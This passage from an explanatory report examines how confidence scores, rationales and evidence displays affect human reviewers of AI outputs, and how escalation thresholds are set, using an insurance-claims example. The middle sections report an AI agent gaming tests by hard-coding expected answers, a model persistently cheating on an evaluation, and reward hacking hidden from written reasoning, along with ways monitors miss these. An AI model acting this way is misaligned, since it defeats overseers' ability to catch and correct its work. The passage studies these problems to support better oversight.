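| 90% of cases | 90% | 78% | 82% |

When the AI is usually right, reviewers do better with its verdict than with evidence alone, because they gain by agreeing with it. But they would then do better still by leaving the decision to the AI. On these figures, the full rationale is the best of the three options only when the AI's accuracy is in a narrow range around 75%, and only by about a point.

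Real reviewers would do better on easier cases, so the lower rows understate their performance. The pattern still explains how a display can look good in a test on ordinary cases and then fail on the doubtful ones that routing selects. An insurer that plans to send its reviewers only low-score claims should test its display on such claims.

### What the low scores did and did not do

Every score on the 280 sentences was between 50% and 62%, and reviewers who were shown a score also saw the word "low". The scores fit the AI's actual accuracy, which was 60.5% on these sentences. Even so, when the AI was wrong, reviewers who saw the score, rationale and verdicts gave the wrong answer about 54% of the time, compared with 38.5% for people who had no help.

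This casts doubt on the idea that an accurate warning will make reviewers suitably sceptical. Haste doesn't seem to explain it, since every form of help slowed people down, and those who saw a score seemed to take longer than those who saw the same display without one. They may have spent the extra time considering the score or following the AI's argument, without looking for evidence against that argument.

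The study does not show that the confidence score caused the over-reliance. Its abstract says that confidence, explanations and labels lead to over-reliance, but two comparisons isolate the effect of the score, and neither shows that it did harm. With a full rationale, the regression coefficient for accuracy on wrong verdicts was −0.77 without the score and −0.64 with it. The score may have reduced the harm slightly or made no difference.

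The other comparison is between showing the verdict with and without the score, in both cases without a rationale. Reviewers who saw the score were significantly less accurate on wrong verdicts than unaided people (a coefficient of −0.36, p = 0.042). Without the score, the drop was not significant. But a significant result beside a non-significant one doesn't prove that the two differ. The coefficient for the verdict alone was between −0.34 and −0.17, at most about one standard error from the coefficient with the score. To show that the score mattered, the researchers would have had to test the difference between the two displays directly.

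The second wave also can't show whether scores direct reviewers' attention to the right cases, which is the main argument for displaying them. Participants saw only scores from 50% to 75%, so they had little reason to check one sentence more carefully than another. The hidden score had already been used to select the doubtful cases. The experiment tests what helps reviewers after that selection, and it found no measurable benefit from showing them the score.

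The benefit of evidence is less certain than the harm from full rationales. The researchers compared each of nine displays against no help, and the result for evidence had a p-value of 0.023. If none of the displays worked and the comparisons were independent, there would be almost a one-in-five chance of at least one p-value that low. In the groups with a bonus, the lead of evidence over no help was 3.5 points, down from 6, and that lead could have been due to chance. Over-reliance on full rationales with verdicts had p-values below 0.001 and appeared again in the groups with a bonus.

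### Practised reviewers

The study's best overall result, 91.3%, came from routing with reviewers who saw search results and evidence. To get this result, the researchers ran another experiment with 264 people so that several would rate each sentence. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 low-score sentences, compared with 71.3% for the unaided people in the first wave.

However, this experiment was open to people who had taken part before, so practice may explain some of the improvement. A third wave, with about 471 people in each of four groups, suggests that practice explains much of it. Unaided individuals were right on 74.1% of the low-score sentences, up from 67.3% in the second wave.

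| Routing with the majority vote of | First wave | Extra experiment | Third wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided reviewers | 89.3% | – | 90.3% |
| Reviewers with evidence | – | 91.3% | 90.5% |
| Reviewers with full rationale and verdicts | – | – | 89.3% |
| Reviewers with full rationale, verdicts and score | – | – | 88.9% |

The fairest comparison is within the third wave, where evidence added only 0.2 points. The columns aren't strictly comparable because the number of ratings per sentence differed between the experiments. Every routing result in the table is above the 87.7% that the AI achieved alone.

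Showing individuals the full rationale, verdicts and score together lowered their accuracy on the low-score sentences to 70.0%, four percentage points below that of individuals with no help (p = 0.004). The same display without the score did not differ significantly from no help. This doesn't establish that the score made the display worse, since the researchers don't report a direct test between the two displays.

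Jain and colleagues attribute the change to skill, because people who get better at checking facts have less to gain from the AI and more to lose from its mistakes. This is plausible, but the third wave also had participants rate all 1,918 sentences instead of only those with low scores. Most of the verdicts they saw came with high scores and were right, so they may have learned to accept the AI's verdicts in general. Some of the apparent improvement in skill may also be due to which participants chose to come back.

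That difference makes the third wave a better test of a visible score than the second. Scores ran from 50% to 100%, and reviewers could see that some verdicts were much more doubtful than others. On the doubtful ones, they still did worse with the whole display than with no display. Across all sentences, the AI's help made reviewers more accurate, though still less accurate than the AI. An average over all cases would therefore have hidden the harm on the cases that most needed human review.

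For the low-score claims, these results support showing the insurance reviewer the relevant lines of the plumber's report and the policy, and withholding the recommendation until she has made her own decision. The insurer should repeat the comparison with its own staff after some months, because help that suits a new reviewer may hinder an experienced one. It should also let reviewers say that they can't decide. Jain and colleagues counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, but in a claims office it could be a good reason to escalate the claim.

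### Explaining why the model is unsure

A score shows a reviewer that the model is uncertain, but not why. One remedy is to have the model explain its uncertainty, for instance by pointing out that two documents conflict. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this in a fact-checking experiment with 208 people (separate from the chatbot survey by Warren, Eser and colleagues).

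Participants judged eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each, they saw a verdict of true or false from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a medium-sized open model, with a certainty score. They could click to read two short passages of evidence the model had used. They had five minutes to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

One group also saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty. To produce it, a program found pairs of phrases in the claim and the evidence that agreed or conflicted, and the model then described how each pair affected its certainty. A second group saw an explanation of the verdict, which summarised the evidence for it. The third saw only a sentence that repeated the verdict and score.

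The verdict was right on four claims and wrong on the other four. The score was above 50% for two of the right verdicts and two of the wrong ones, and below 50% for the rest, so it gave no information about which verdicts were right.

| Share who used the AI's verdict | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% | 73.4% |
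| Verdict wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% | 35.7% |
| High certainty | 57.9% | 65.6% | 64.5% | 62.6% |
| Low certainty | 45.7% | 50.0% | 43.8% | 46.5% |

If using a right verdict and researching a wrong one count as correct choices, people chose correctly 69.6% of the time with uncertainty explained, 68.3% with the verdict explained and 68.7% with no explanation. The implied d′ is about 1.0 in all three groups. The researchers had expected explanations of uncertainty to reduce over-reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that includes the published version of the study, reports no significant difference between the groups in a direct test of this (p = 0.307).

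Acceptance of wrong verdicts was still seven points lower when the explanation covered the uncertainty than when it covered the verdict. The researchers planned the experiment to detect medium-sized effects, so it could easily have missed a real seven-point difference.

High certainty scores raised people's use of the verdict by 16 points, although half of the verdicts at each certainty level were wrong. A general tendency to follow high scores therefore could not have made people more accurate. Each combination of certainty and correctness had only two claims, so some of the 16 points may come from differences between the claims themselves.

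The low scores were also odd. The model called one claim about windmills false with 31% certainty. The instructions described the score as confidence that the verdict was correct, which would make the claim more likely to be true than false unless a third answer was possible. The researchers had based the score on the entropy of three possible answers, which few participants could have guessed.

The explanations of uncertainty were also not very good. For a claim about windmills, the evidence included a fact-checker's headline denying that a professor had said windmills would "never generate" the energy needed to build them. The explanation counted the headline as evidence against the claim, but then quoted "never generate" from it as agreeing with the claim, and so as a reason for doubt. One participant found some of these explanations "very contradictory and confused". The experiment therefore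 doesn't rule out that a clear explanation of the sources of the model's uncertainty would help.

### When the evidence is one click away

In Warren and colleagues' study, 64% of the 208 participants opened both evidence passages for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants reported basing their decisions on the evidence 68% of the time, compared with 52% for the explanation and 31% for the certainty score.

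The model rated the claim that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics as true with 73% certainty, one of the higher scores in the experiment. Yet one of the two passages contained the answer "Yes, but not all tea bags". A reviewer who checked only low-scoring claims would have missed this error, which could have been caught by reading the passage.

Explanations reduced this checking. Among people with no explanation, 83% opened every passage, compared with 55% of those who saw uncertainty explained and 57% of those who saw the verdict explained. People who saw explanations did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts, perhaps because the explanations quoted the important parts of the evidence. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

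Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people evaluate the AI successfully. Their experiment can't establish this, because every participant had the evidence. The thesis adds that people relied less on the AI's verdict when they reported using the evidence. The evidence may have made them more critical, or people who already doubted a verdict may have turned to the evidence. Participants also faced no penalty for choosing more research, so the share who used wrong verdicts might be higher than 36% in an office with forty claims to clear.

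The passages did not name their sources, to keep participants from judging them by reputation. Some participants looked for other signs of quality and gave more credit to passages with statistics. An insurance reviewer may likewise find a quotation with a figure more convincing than it deserves, so the display should also show which document the quotation comes from.

### Links and contradictions

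Most chatbots link to sources instead of showing passages from them on the same screen. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared links with explanations in an experiment with 308 people. Each participant answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional AI that was right on four of them. The AI's answers appeared alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both, but never with a confidence score.

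| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The d′ is negative in the first two rows because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the AI's errors looked more plausible than its right answers. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, and mostly affected the criterion. Links made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. This matches the difference between evidence and verdicts in Jain and colleagues' second wave, which used a different task and different participants.

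The effect of links was modest, and people still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. One reason is that participants clicked at least one link in only about a quarter of the cases where links appeared, and 189 of the 308 never clicked any. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but did not click. People who click may be more careful anyway, so this gap may overstate the effect of the links. The links were also favourable examples, since they all worked, were relevant and mostly led to accurate information.

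More people may read the evidence if it is on the same screen. Only 45 of the 308 participants clicked a link every time they had the chance, whereas nearly two thirds of Warren and colleagues' participants opened both passages for every claim. The tasks differed in other ways, and a passage of a few sentences is quicker to read than a web page. Still, an insurer could easily show the exclusion clause beside the recommendation instead of linking to a forty-page policy.

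Kim and colleagues also found that three of the 12 explanations written for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent.

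The researchers did not plant these contradictions, so the difference may partly reflect the three questions where they occurred. The 70% figure is more worrying, because everything a reader needed to reject the Brazil answer was in a single paragraph. Kim and colleagues suggest having software detect and highlight contradictions. The highlighting would give the insurance reviewer two specific statements to compare.

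Participants could also write a follow-up question for the AI, but never saw a reply. When the AI was wrong, 65% of participants wrote one after a bare answer, 47% after an answer with links, and 28% after an answer with an explanation. Writing a question is not the same as escalating a case, but people do both when something still seems unresolved. An insurer that relies on its reviewers to escalate doubtful claims should check whether a fluent rationale makes them do so less often.

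## Detecting misbehaviour as opposed to honest error

Every failure considered so far has been an honest error, such as a misread exclusion, a missed tumour or a false alarm. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can also fail by competently doing something its users did not want. A score that estimates the work's chance of success may then be both high and accurate.

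### Three failures of one coding agent

Suppose the insurer asks a coding agent to repair the program that calculates payments for water damage. Each of 20 automated tests contains a sample claim and the correct payment. When the agent finishes, it states its confidence that the repaired program will pass all 20.

| Failure | What the agent did | Stated confidence | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
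| Wrong and unsure | Guessed how two policy limits combine | 55% | Three tests fail |
| Wrong and sure | Rounded payments down when the policy rounds them up | 97% | Three tests fail |
| Competent, but doing something it should not | Stored the expected payments for the 20 sample claims | 99% | All tests pass |

When the agent is unsure about the limits, the low score gives the reviewer a reason to look. When it makes the rounding mistake confidently, a more accurate score, such as 40%, would have warned her. No improvement in scoring would help with the stored payments, because the 99% refers to the tests, which do pass. The program is still as faulty as before on claims outside the tests.

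Recalibration would change nothing here. If 100 agents gamed their tests in this way and each stated 99%, about 99 would pass, and their developers would record almost perfect calibration. But the 99% does not measure whether customers will get the right amount, which is what the insurer wants to know. A reviewer who sees the figure beside 20 passed tests may well think it does.

In the earlier example of 20 flaws among 100 items, a good score helped the reviewer catch 11 flaws, one more than she caught without a display. Suppose that three of the 20 are gamed tests with high scores, and that the score works as well as before on the other 17. If she reviews in the same way, she can expect to catch 9.95 flaws in total, slightly fewer than the 10 she caught without a display. Of the three gamed tests, she can expect to catch 0.6, compared with 1.5 without a display. This assumes that a high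 score reassures her as much about misbehaviour as about honest error, which seems likely because the screen looks the same in both cases.

The timing of the score may matter. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports that a model tried to cheat so persistently on a cybersecurity evaluation that it set off a security alert. A set-up mistake had made the evaluation impossible to solve. An accurate estimate, made beforehand, of the chance of solving the task as instructed would have been near zero, so any later success would have looked suspicious. A score given only after an agent has found a shortcut would not raise that suspicion. An insurer could therefore ask for both estimates and investigate large jumps between them. This is only a suggestion, and it needs better forecasts than ChatGPT's overconfident ones for the open conjectures in geometry.

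### What a score would have to estimate

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that monitoring should detect mistakes, unsanctioned strategies and attempts at unauthorised actions. A correctness score covers only mistakes. To cover the other two, a score would have to estimate the chance that the agent exceeded its authorisation, given its instructions, permissions and recorded actions.

The same action can be authorised in one task and not in another. Deleting a test is routine if the insurer asked the agent to clear out old tests, but alarming if the agent was told to make the tests pass. Someone at the insurer therefore has to write down what the agent may do. Where the instructions don't cover a case, the score is based on a guess about what the insurer would have wanted.

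Scoring each action separately could miss the gamed tests, because the agent only edited the payment program and ran the tests, and it had permission to do both. The problem appears only when someone compares the finished program with the purpose of the task. An authorization score would therefore have to cover the whole piece of work, and the reviewer would also need to see what raised the suspicion, in this case 20 payments written into the code.

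The agent itself is a poor choice to produce this score. If it has misunderstood its limits, its score will reflect the same misunderstanding, and if it has a reason to hide what it did, its score is nearly useless. Developers typically have a second AI model monitor the agent by reading its actions and the reasoning it wrote while planning them, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* judges monitors by their discrimination, which here means how well their suspicion scores separate harmless records of an agent's work from malicious ones, rather than correct outputs from incorrect ones.

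Reviewers don't need a probability to answer some questions about an agent's conduct. For example, an ordinary log can show whether the agent changed a file it was told to leave alone, and the display can present the answer as a fact.

Misbehaviour is also likely to be rarer than honest error, which lowers the share of alerts that are real. Suppose one task in 1,000 involves a breach, and the monitor flags 90% of breaches and 1% of other tasks. Out of 100,000 tasks, it flags 90 breaches and 999 harmless cases, so about one alert in 12 is real. When about that share of alarms was real, students in the simulated chemical plant ignored most of them unless they could check them within seconds. Working out what an agent did takes much longer, so reviewers may start to ignore a monitor like this unless its alerts include the evidence.

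The absence of an alert is weak evidence too. AISI adjusted its cheating monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and it treats the resulting counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. This is one argument for random audits, which don't depend on any score.

None of the experiments on uncertainty displays in the earlier sections asked people to find deliberate misbehaviour or showed them a suspicion score. The closest evidence comes from studies of people reviewing agents' work, but those studies also used honest errors, so any conclusion about misbehaviour is an inference.

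### Code that had passed its checks

In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, the automatic checks missed every hidden defect, so participants saw what the insurer's reviewer would see if an agent had gamed its tests. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. In each of two rounds, every participant had one task with a hidden defect. Participants rated their confidence in the finished code from 1 to 5.

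| | Hidden defects fixed | Average confidence when fixed | Average confidence when missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 10 of 36 | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Second round | 18 of 35 | 4.22 | 3.94 |

Participants were almost equally confident whether or not they had fixed the defect. They fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% of those in a task called "Conflicts". Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many they fixed, so an insurer should probably choose its code reviewers for their programming skill.

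Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had turned out. They then fixed almost twice as many defects, but their average confidence hardly changed. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but participants probably also did better because they had learned to expect hidden problems. One said the results "made me think there might be a trap". Reviewers who have never knowingly seen a gamed test don't have that reason to look for one.

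People's ratings of how carefully they had checked were more informative than their ratings of how confident they felt. The sixteen participants who fixed one hidden defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the one they fixed. These ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's checks, because people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others.

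One participant ran the supplied tests and the automatic checks and said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another noticed that the supplied example left out one of the requirements, tested that requirement and saw the code fail. Testing beyond the supplied cases would also work on the insurer's payment program, where almost any claim outside the 20 would reveal that the agent had only stored answers. Gamed tests may therefore be easier to expose than some honest errors, such as the ignored refunds, which appeared only when someone tested a charge with a refund.

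That depends on the reviewer trying something new, which many participants did not do. The insurance reviewer would learn nothing about stored answers by rerunning a supplied example, and an agent that had gamed the tests would be a poor judge of whether it had done so.

### Faster and surer, but no better at finding errors

Programmers can run the code they review, but for many other tasks a reviewer has to work from the agent's trace, the record of its steps and the reasons it gave for them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies on how to present such traces. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser, and each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

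In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and could watch, correct or take over from the agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent had not found the child's price and had estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. In another task, the trace listed three items as added to a shopping cart. The browser showed two, but the participant believed the trace.

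The made-up price is close to the border between honest error and misbehaviour, because the user had asked for a saving based on real prices. Even a low confidence score for the final sum would not have shown the user that one of the figures was a guess.

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary of finished tasks and asked participants whether the agent's answer was correct. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist showed which requirements the answer met and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Each kind of summary was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

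When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I could follow a similar process as it did". A sensible series of steps does not show that the agent carried out each one properly. It is also weak evidence against misbehaviour, because an agent that gamed its tests could describe reading the program, editing it and running the tests, just as an honest one could.

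The final study added an improved checklist to the trace, the closest thing to an uncertainty display in the three studies. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer. They were right 72.9% of the time with the original display and 77.1% with the new one.

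The published percentages and confidence ratings allow a fuller breakdown. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when an error was caught (seconds) | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence after catching an error | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence after missing an error | 3.6 | 4.8 |
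| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.1 | 4.7 |

Accuracy improved slightly with the new display, entirely because people rejected fewer correct answers. They caught the same number of errors with either display. They seemed to catch them faster with the new one, though the difference in time could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that free use of the web may have reduced the difference between the displays, since many participants did the task themselves.

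Reviewers' confidence was less useful for identifying their mistakes with the new display. With the original display, they were much less confident when they wrongly accepted an answer than when they rightly accepted one (3.6 versus 5.1), so an employer could have sent the hesitant acceptances to a second reviewer. With the new display, the two ratings were almost the same (4.8 and 4.7). However, reviewers wrongly accepted only 11 answers with each display, and the rise in their confidence in those cases is barely distinguishable from chance.

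The researchers think the prominent green ticks may have contributed to this. They had set the marks by hand to match the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick. One participant said of the agent that "it's 100% confident [with] the check mark". A display built this way would probably show the payment program as a complete success, with a green tick beside "passes all tests". To help detect misbehaviour, the marks would have to come from a separate check of the evidence, and the requirements would have to include what the agent must not do.

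### How developers describe their own checking

Experiments with time limits and planted defects may not reflect how people work when the code is their own. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who used coding agents at least weekly, 12 of them daily. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the work with it, watching it work, and reviewing the result.

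Some developers treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct, much as participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment relied on the automatic checks. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. This aim is often sensible, since fully reviewing every change would cancel much of the benefit of using an agent. But efficient oversight is least safe when the agent's work is aimed at passing the tests.

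Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and the interviews recorded only what developers said they do. The study can't show how many errors these habits let through, but it suggests that the habits seen in the laboratory are not just a product of artificial tasks.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), which argues for better support for overseers, draws on the same interviews and reports that developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. If the insurer's reviewer approved the plan "correct the payment rules and run the tests", she might not look for anything else in the finished program.

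Mitchell and colleagues also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve many requests in a row stop paying attention to them. This is a particular problem for an authorization score because if a tired reviewer has clicked "allow" on everything, the log will record permission for every action, and a monitor that relies on the log will find no breach.

### What written reasoning can leave out

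Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text sometimes reveals misbehaviour. A coding agent might write that it can't fix the program and will store the expected answers instead. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers monitor such reasoning alongside other safety methods, but warns that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that its usefulness may be fragile.

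Training can make a model's written reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour. One example involves reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task as intended, for instance by gaming its tests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features typical of hacked solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

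Anyone who judged the model by how often its reasoning mentioned hacking would have thought the hacking was disappearing. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, these mentions stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop.

These figures also show how much a reviewer can learn from reasoning that contains nothing suspicious. Suppose one solution in ten is a hack, and the reasoning behind honest solutions never mentions hacking. At the start of the run, a solution with clean reasoning has a 1.2% chance of being a hack. By the end, the chance is 3.9%. Clean reasoning is still reassuring compared with the 10% base rate, but about three times as many hacks get past a reviewer who relies on it. Reasoning that mentions a hack is good evidence of one at both points.

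Newer models can also solve harder mathematics problems without written working. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best model tested earlier, according to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they still had difficulty sustaining this in very long texts. AISI tested this only by explicitly telling models to leave something out, and the report gives no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use.

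Both results concern what models can do, which may differ from what they usually do. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies the same two abilities and calls them imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model through its reasoning. It still concludes that models will become harder to monitor in this way as they become more capable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on AISI's tests, says that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

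A gap in the reasoning is much harder for the insurance reviewer to notice than a suspicious remark. Readers in Park and colleagues' experiment likewise overlooked missing steps more often than any other flaw. To find a gap, the reviewer would have to compare the reasoning with the record of what the agent did and with the finished program.

Jordan Taylor, who co-wrote the AISI report, said in a personal note that when AI systems deliberately do bad things today, their overseers can usually catch them, for example by reading the written reasoning or because the systems admit it. Taylor expects this to become harder as models improve. The assessment covers everything investigators can use, including automated monitors and tests of a model's internal workings. A reviewer who has only one trace and one score, with forty more claims to check, has far less evidence.

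## Rules for sending cases to human review

The forty claims on the insurance reviewer's list come from the insurer's escalation rule. The rule sends some claims to people and lets the model settle the rest, so reviewers can only catch errors in the claims they receive.

### Abstaining and deferring

In selective prediction, a model gives no answer when its confidence is low. Research on this goes back to 1970, when Chow studied programs that could reject a case instead of classifying it. The developer sets a threshold, and the system accepts every output that scores at or above it. Coverage is the share of cases the system accepts. Selective risk is the average loss on those cases, which equals the error rate if all errors count equally. A system can reach a very low error rate by accepting almost nothing, so each measure is hard to interpret without the other.

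Raising the threshold can't increase coverage, and it may not reduce the error rate. Lonkar (2026) points out in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* that developers have to check the effect on errors with real data, because it depends on how well the score separates correct outputs from incorrect ones.

A selective predictor abstains when the model is likely to be wrong. Learning to defer also takes the reviewer's accuracy into account, so the system hands over a case when a person is likely to do better. The two methods differ on claims that are as hard for the reviewer as for the model, such as one with blurred photographs.

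In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) built a system that decides which photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti to send to a person. About seven in ten of the cameras' photographs contain no animal. An AI scores each photograph from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to show an animal, and the system sends those with scores in a middle range to a person. The researchers chose this range by comparing the AI's accuracy with that of volunteers who had labelled the same photographs, and they limited human review to about 1% of photographs. They estimated that this would cut the human work on a month's photographs from 302 hours to about three.

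The AI was right on 97.8% of the test photographs it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred, so the system deferred photographs the AI was more likely to get wrong. However, it deferred only 1,297 of about 150,000 photographs, and roughly six of every seven errors were on photographs it kept.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the model is right about a claim, h the chance that the decision is right after review, L the cost of an error and c the cost of a review. If the insurer accepts the model's answer, its expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it pays for a review, its expected loss is c + (1 − h)L. Review is the cheaper choice when

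(h − p)L > c

or, put as a threshold on the score, when

p < h − c ÷ L

Lonkar proves the same rule in terms of the errors that remain after review. With L = 100, c = 5 and h = 0.75, the insurer should escalate claims that the model has less than a 70% chance of getting right. At exactly 70%, a review raises the chance of a right decision by five points, a benefit worth 5, which equals the cost of the review.

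The next table adds a senior adjuster who is right 95% of the time but costs 40 per claim.

| Cost of an error | Send to the reviewer if p is below | Send to the senior adjuster if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | never |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.745 | 0.91 |

The cut-off is always below h, because the insurer gains nothing by sending a claim to someone less likely than the model to get it right, however serious an error would be. When an error would be serious, the insurer has a reason to find a better reviewer. The senior adjuster costs 35 more than the ordinary reviewer and is right 20 percentage points more often, so she is the better choice for a doubtful claim once an error costs more than 175.

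The stakes, L, also affect the order of review. If more claims qualify than the reviewer has time to check, she should start with those that have the largest (h − p)L per minute of review. A claim with p = 0.70 and L = 1,000 gives 50, while one with p = 0.50 and L = 100 gives 25. If both take equally long to check, she should check the first claim first, although a rule based only on confidence would reverse the order because the model's confidence in that claim is higher.

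The insurer may not be able to put a price on every error. Lonkar suggests sorting the facts in a document into classes before testing, from cosmetic to legally critical. The class depends on how people will use the fact, so a wrong date may matter little in a search index but a great deal if it sets a filing deadline. Lonkar would also set limits on critical errors and on the review workload in advance, and would not let a system run unattended if no threshold met both.

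### Testing the display and the threshold together

The rule treats h as a property of the reviewer, but h also depends on what she sees. Suppose a display with a confident rationale leads her to repeat more of the model's errors, and h falls from 0.75 to 0.65. The cut-off then falls from 0.70 to 0.60. If the insurer keeps it at 0.70, she will still get claims that the model has, say, a 68% chance of getting right. Reviewing each of those claims costs 5 in time and, on average, another 3 in extra errors.

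*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 items on which an AI had low confidence, 46 of which the AI had answered correctly. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers made them much more accurate on those 46, but not significantly more accurate on the other 76. Another group answered smaller parts of each task without seeing the AI's answers. They were 25 percentage points less accurate on the 46 items than the group that saw two answers, and the two groups did not differ significantly on the 76. As in Jain and colleagues' experiment, the best display therefore depends on which cases the threshold selects.

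An insurer can deal with this by measuring h before it chooses a display and a cut-off. In a fact-checking experiment, *AI Design Sufficient Statistics* (2025) first measures how accurate people are at different levels of the AI's assessment and then calculates the best design from the results. The insurer could randomly assign doubtful claims to different displays, measure h for each display in each band of scores, and compare the total cost of errors and reviews when each display is used with its best cut-off. It needs separate bands because h may fall along with p, and a single average would then make reviewing the most doubtful claims look more useful than it is.

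In Bondi and colleagues' study, the deferred photographs were hard for people too. Individual volunteers had labelled about 96% of all photographs correctly, but when 198 other people judged 80 of the deferred ones, they were right only 58.4% of the time without any message from the AI. The researchers had picked those 80 so that the AI was right on half of them, which made them harder still.

Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction and 20 with both. Values marked "about" are calculated from the published averages.

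| Message beside the photograph | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

The note alone raised accuracy by 3.5 points, which would raise the cut-off in the cost rule by the same amount, and showing the note adds no cost. Showing the prediction did harm because people followed it when it was wrong. On photographs the AI got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with an average of 50.6% for the other three messages.

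On photographs the AI got right, seeing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points, because people mostly gave the same answers without it. By these figures, showing the prediction would help on balance if the AI were right on more than about 63% of the deferred photographs. It was right on 57.7% of them, so in real use the prediction would have lowered accuracy by less than one point. The experiment shows a larger drop because a larger share of its photographs were ones the AI got wrong.

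The researchers think the note made people concentrate harder, though they did not measure how long people took. Participants saw it on half of the photographs, so it marked some as more difficult than others. A reviewer who gets only deferred claims would see the same note every time, and it might soon have no effect.

Withholding the model's answer on doubtful cases may also change how people respond to the answers it does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. The researchers chose at random when to withhold advice, so the selective AI's advice was no better. People who considered themselves expert still accepted more of the selective AI's advice, apparently because they had less advice to weigh against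 their own judgement, while others tended to accept less. The advice was always appropriate, so the self-described experts benefited from accepting it. An insurer would also need to know whether its senior adjusters would accept more bad advice, which the experiment can't show.

### The same threshold in eight set-ups

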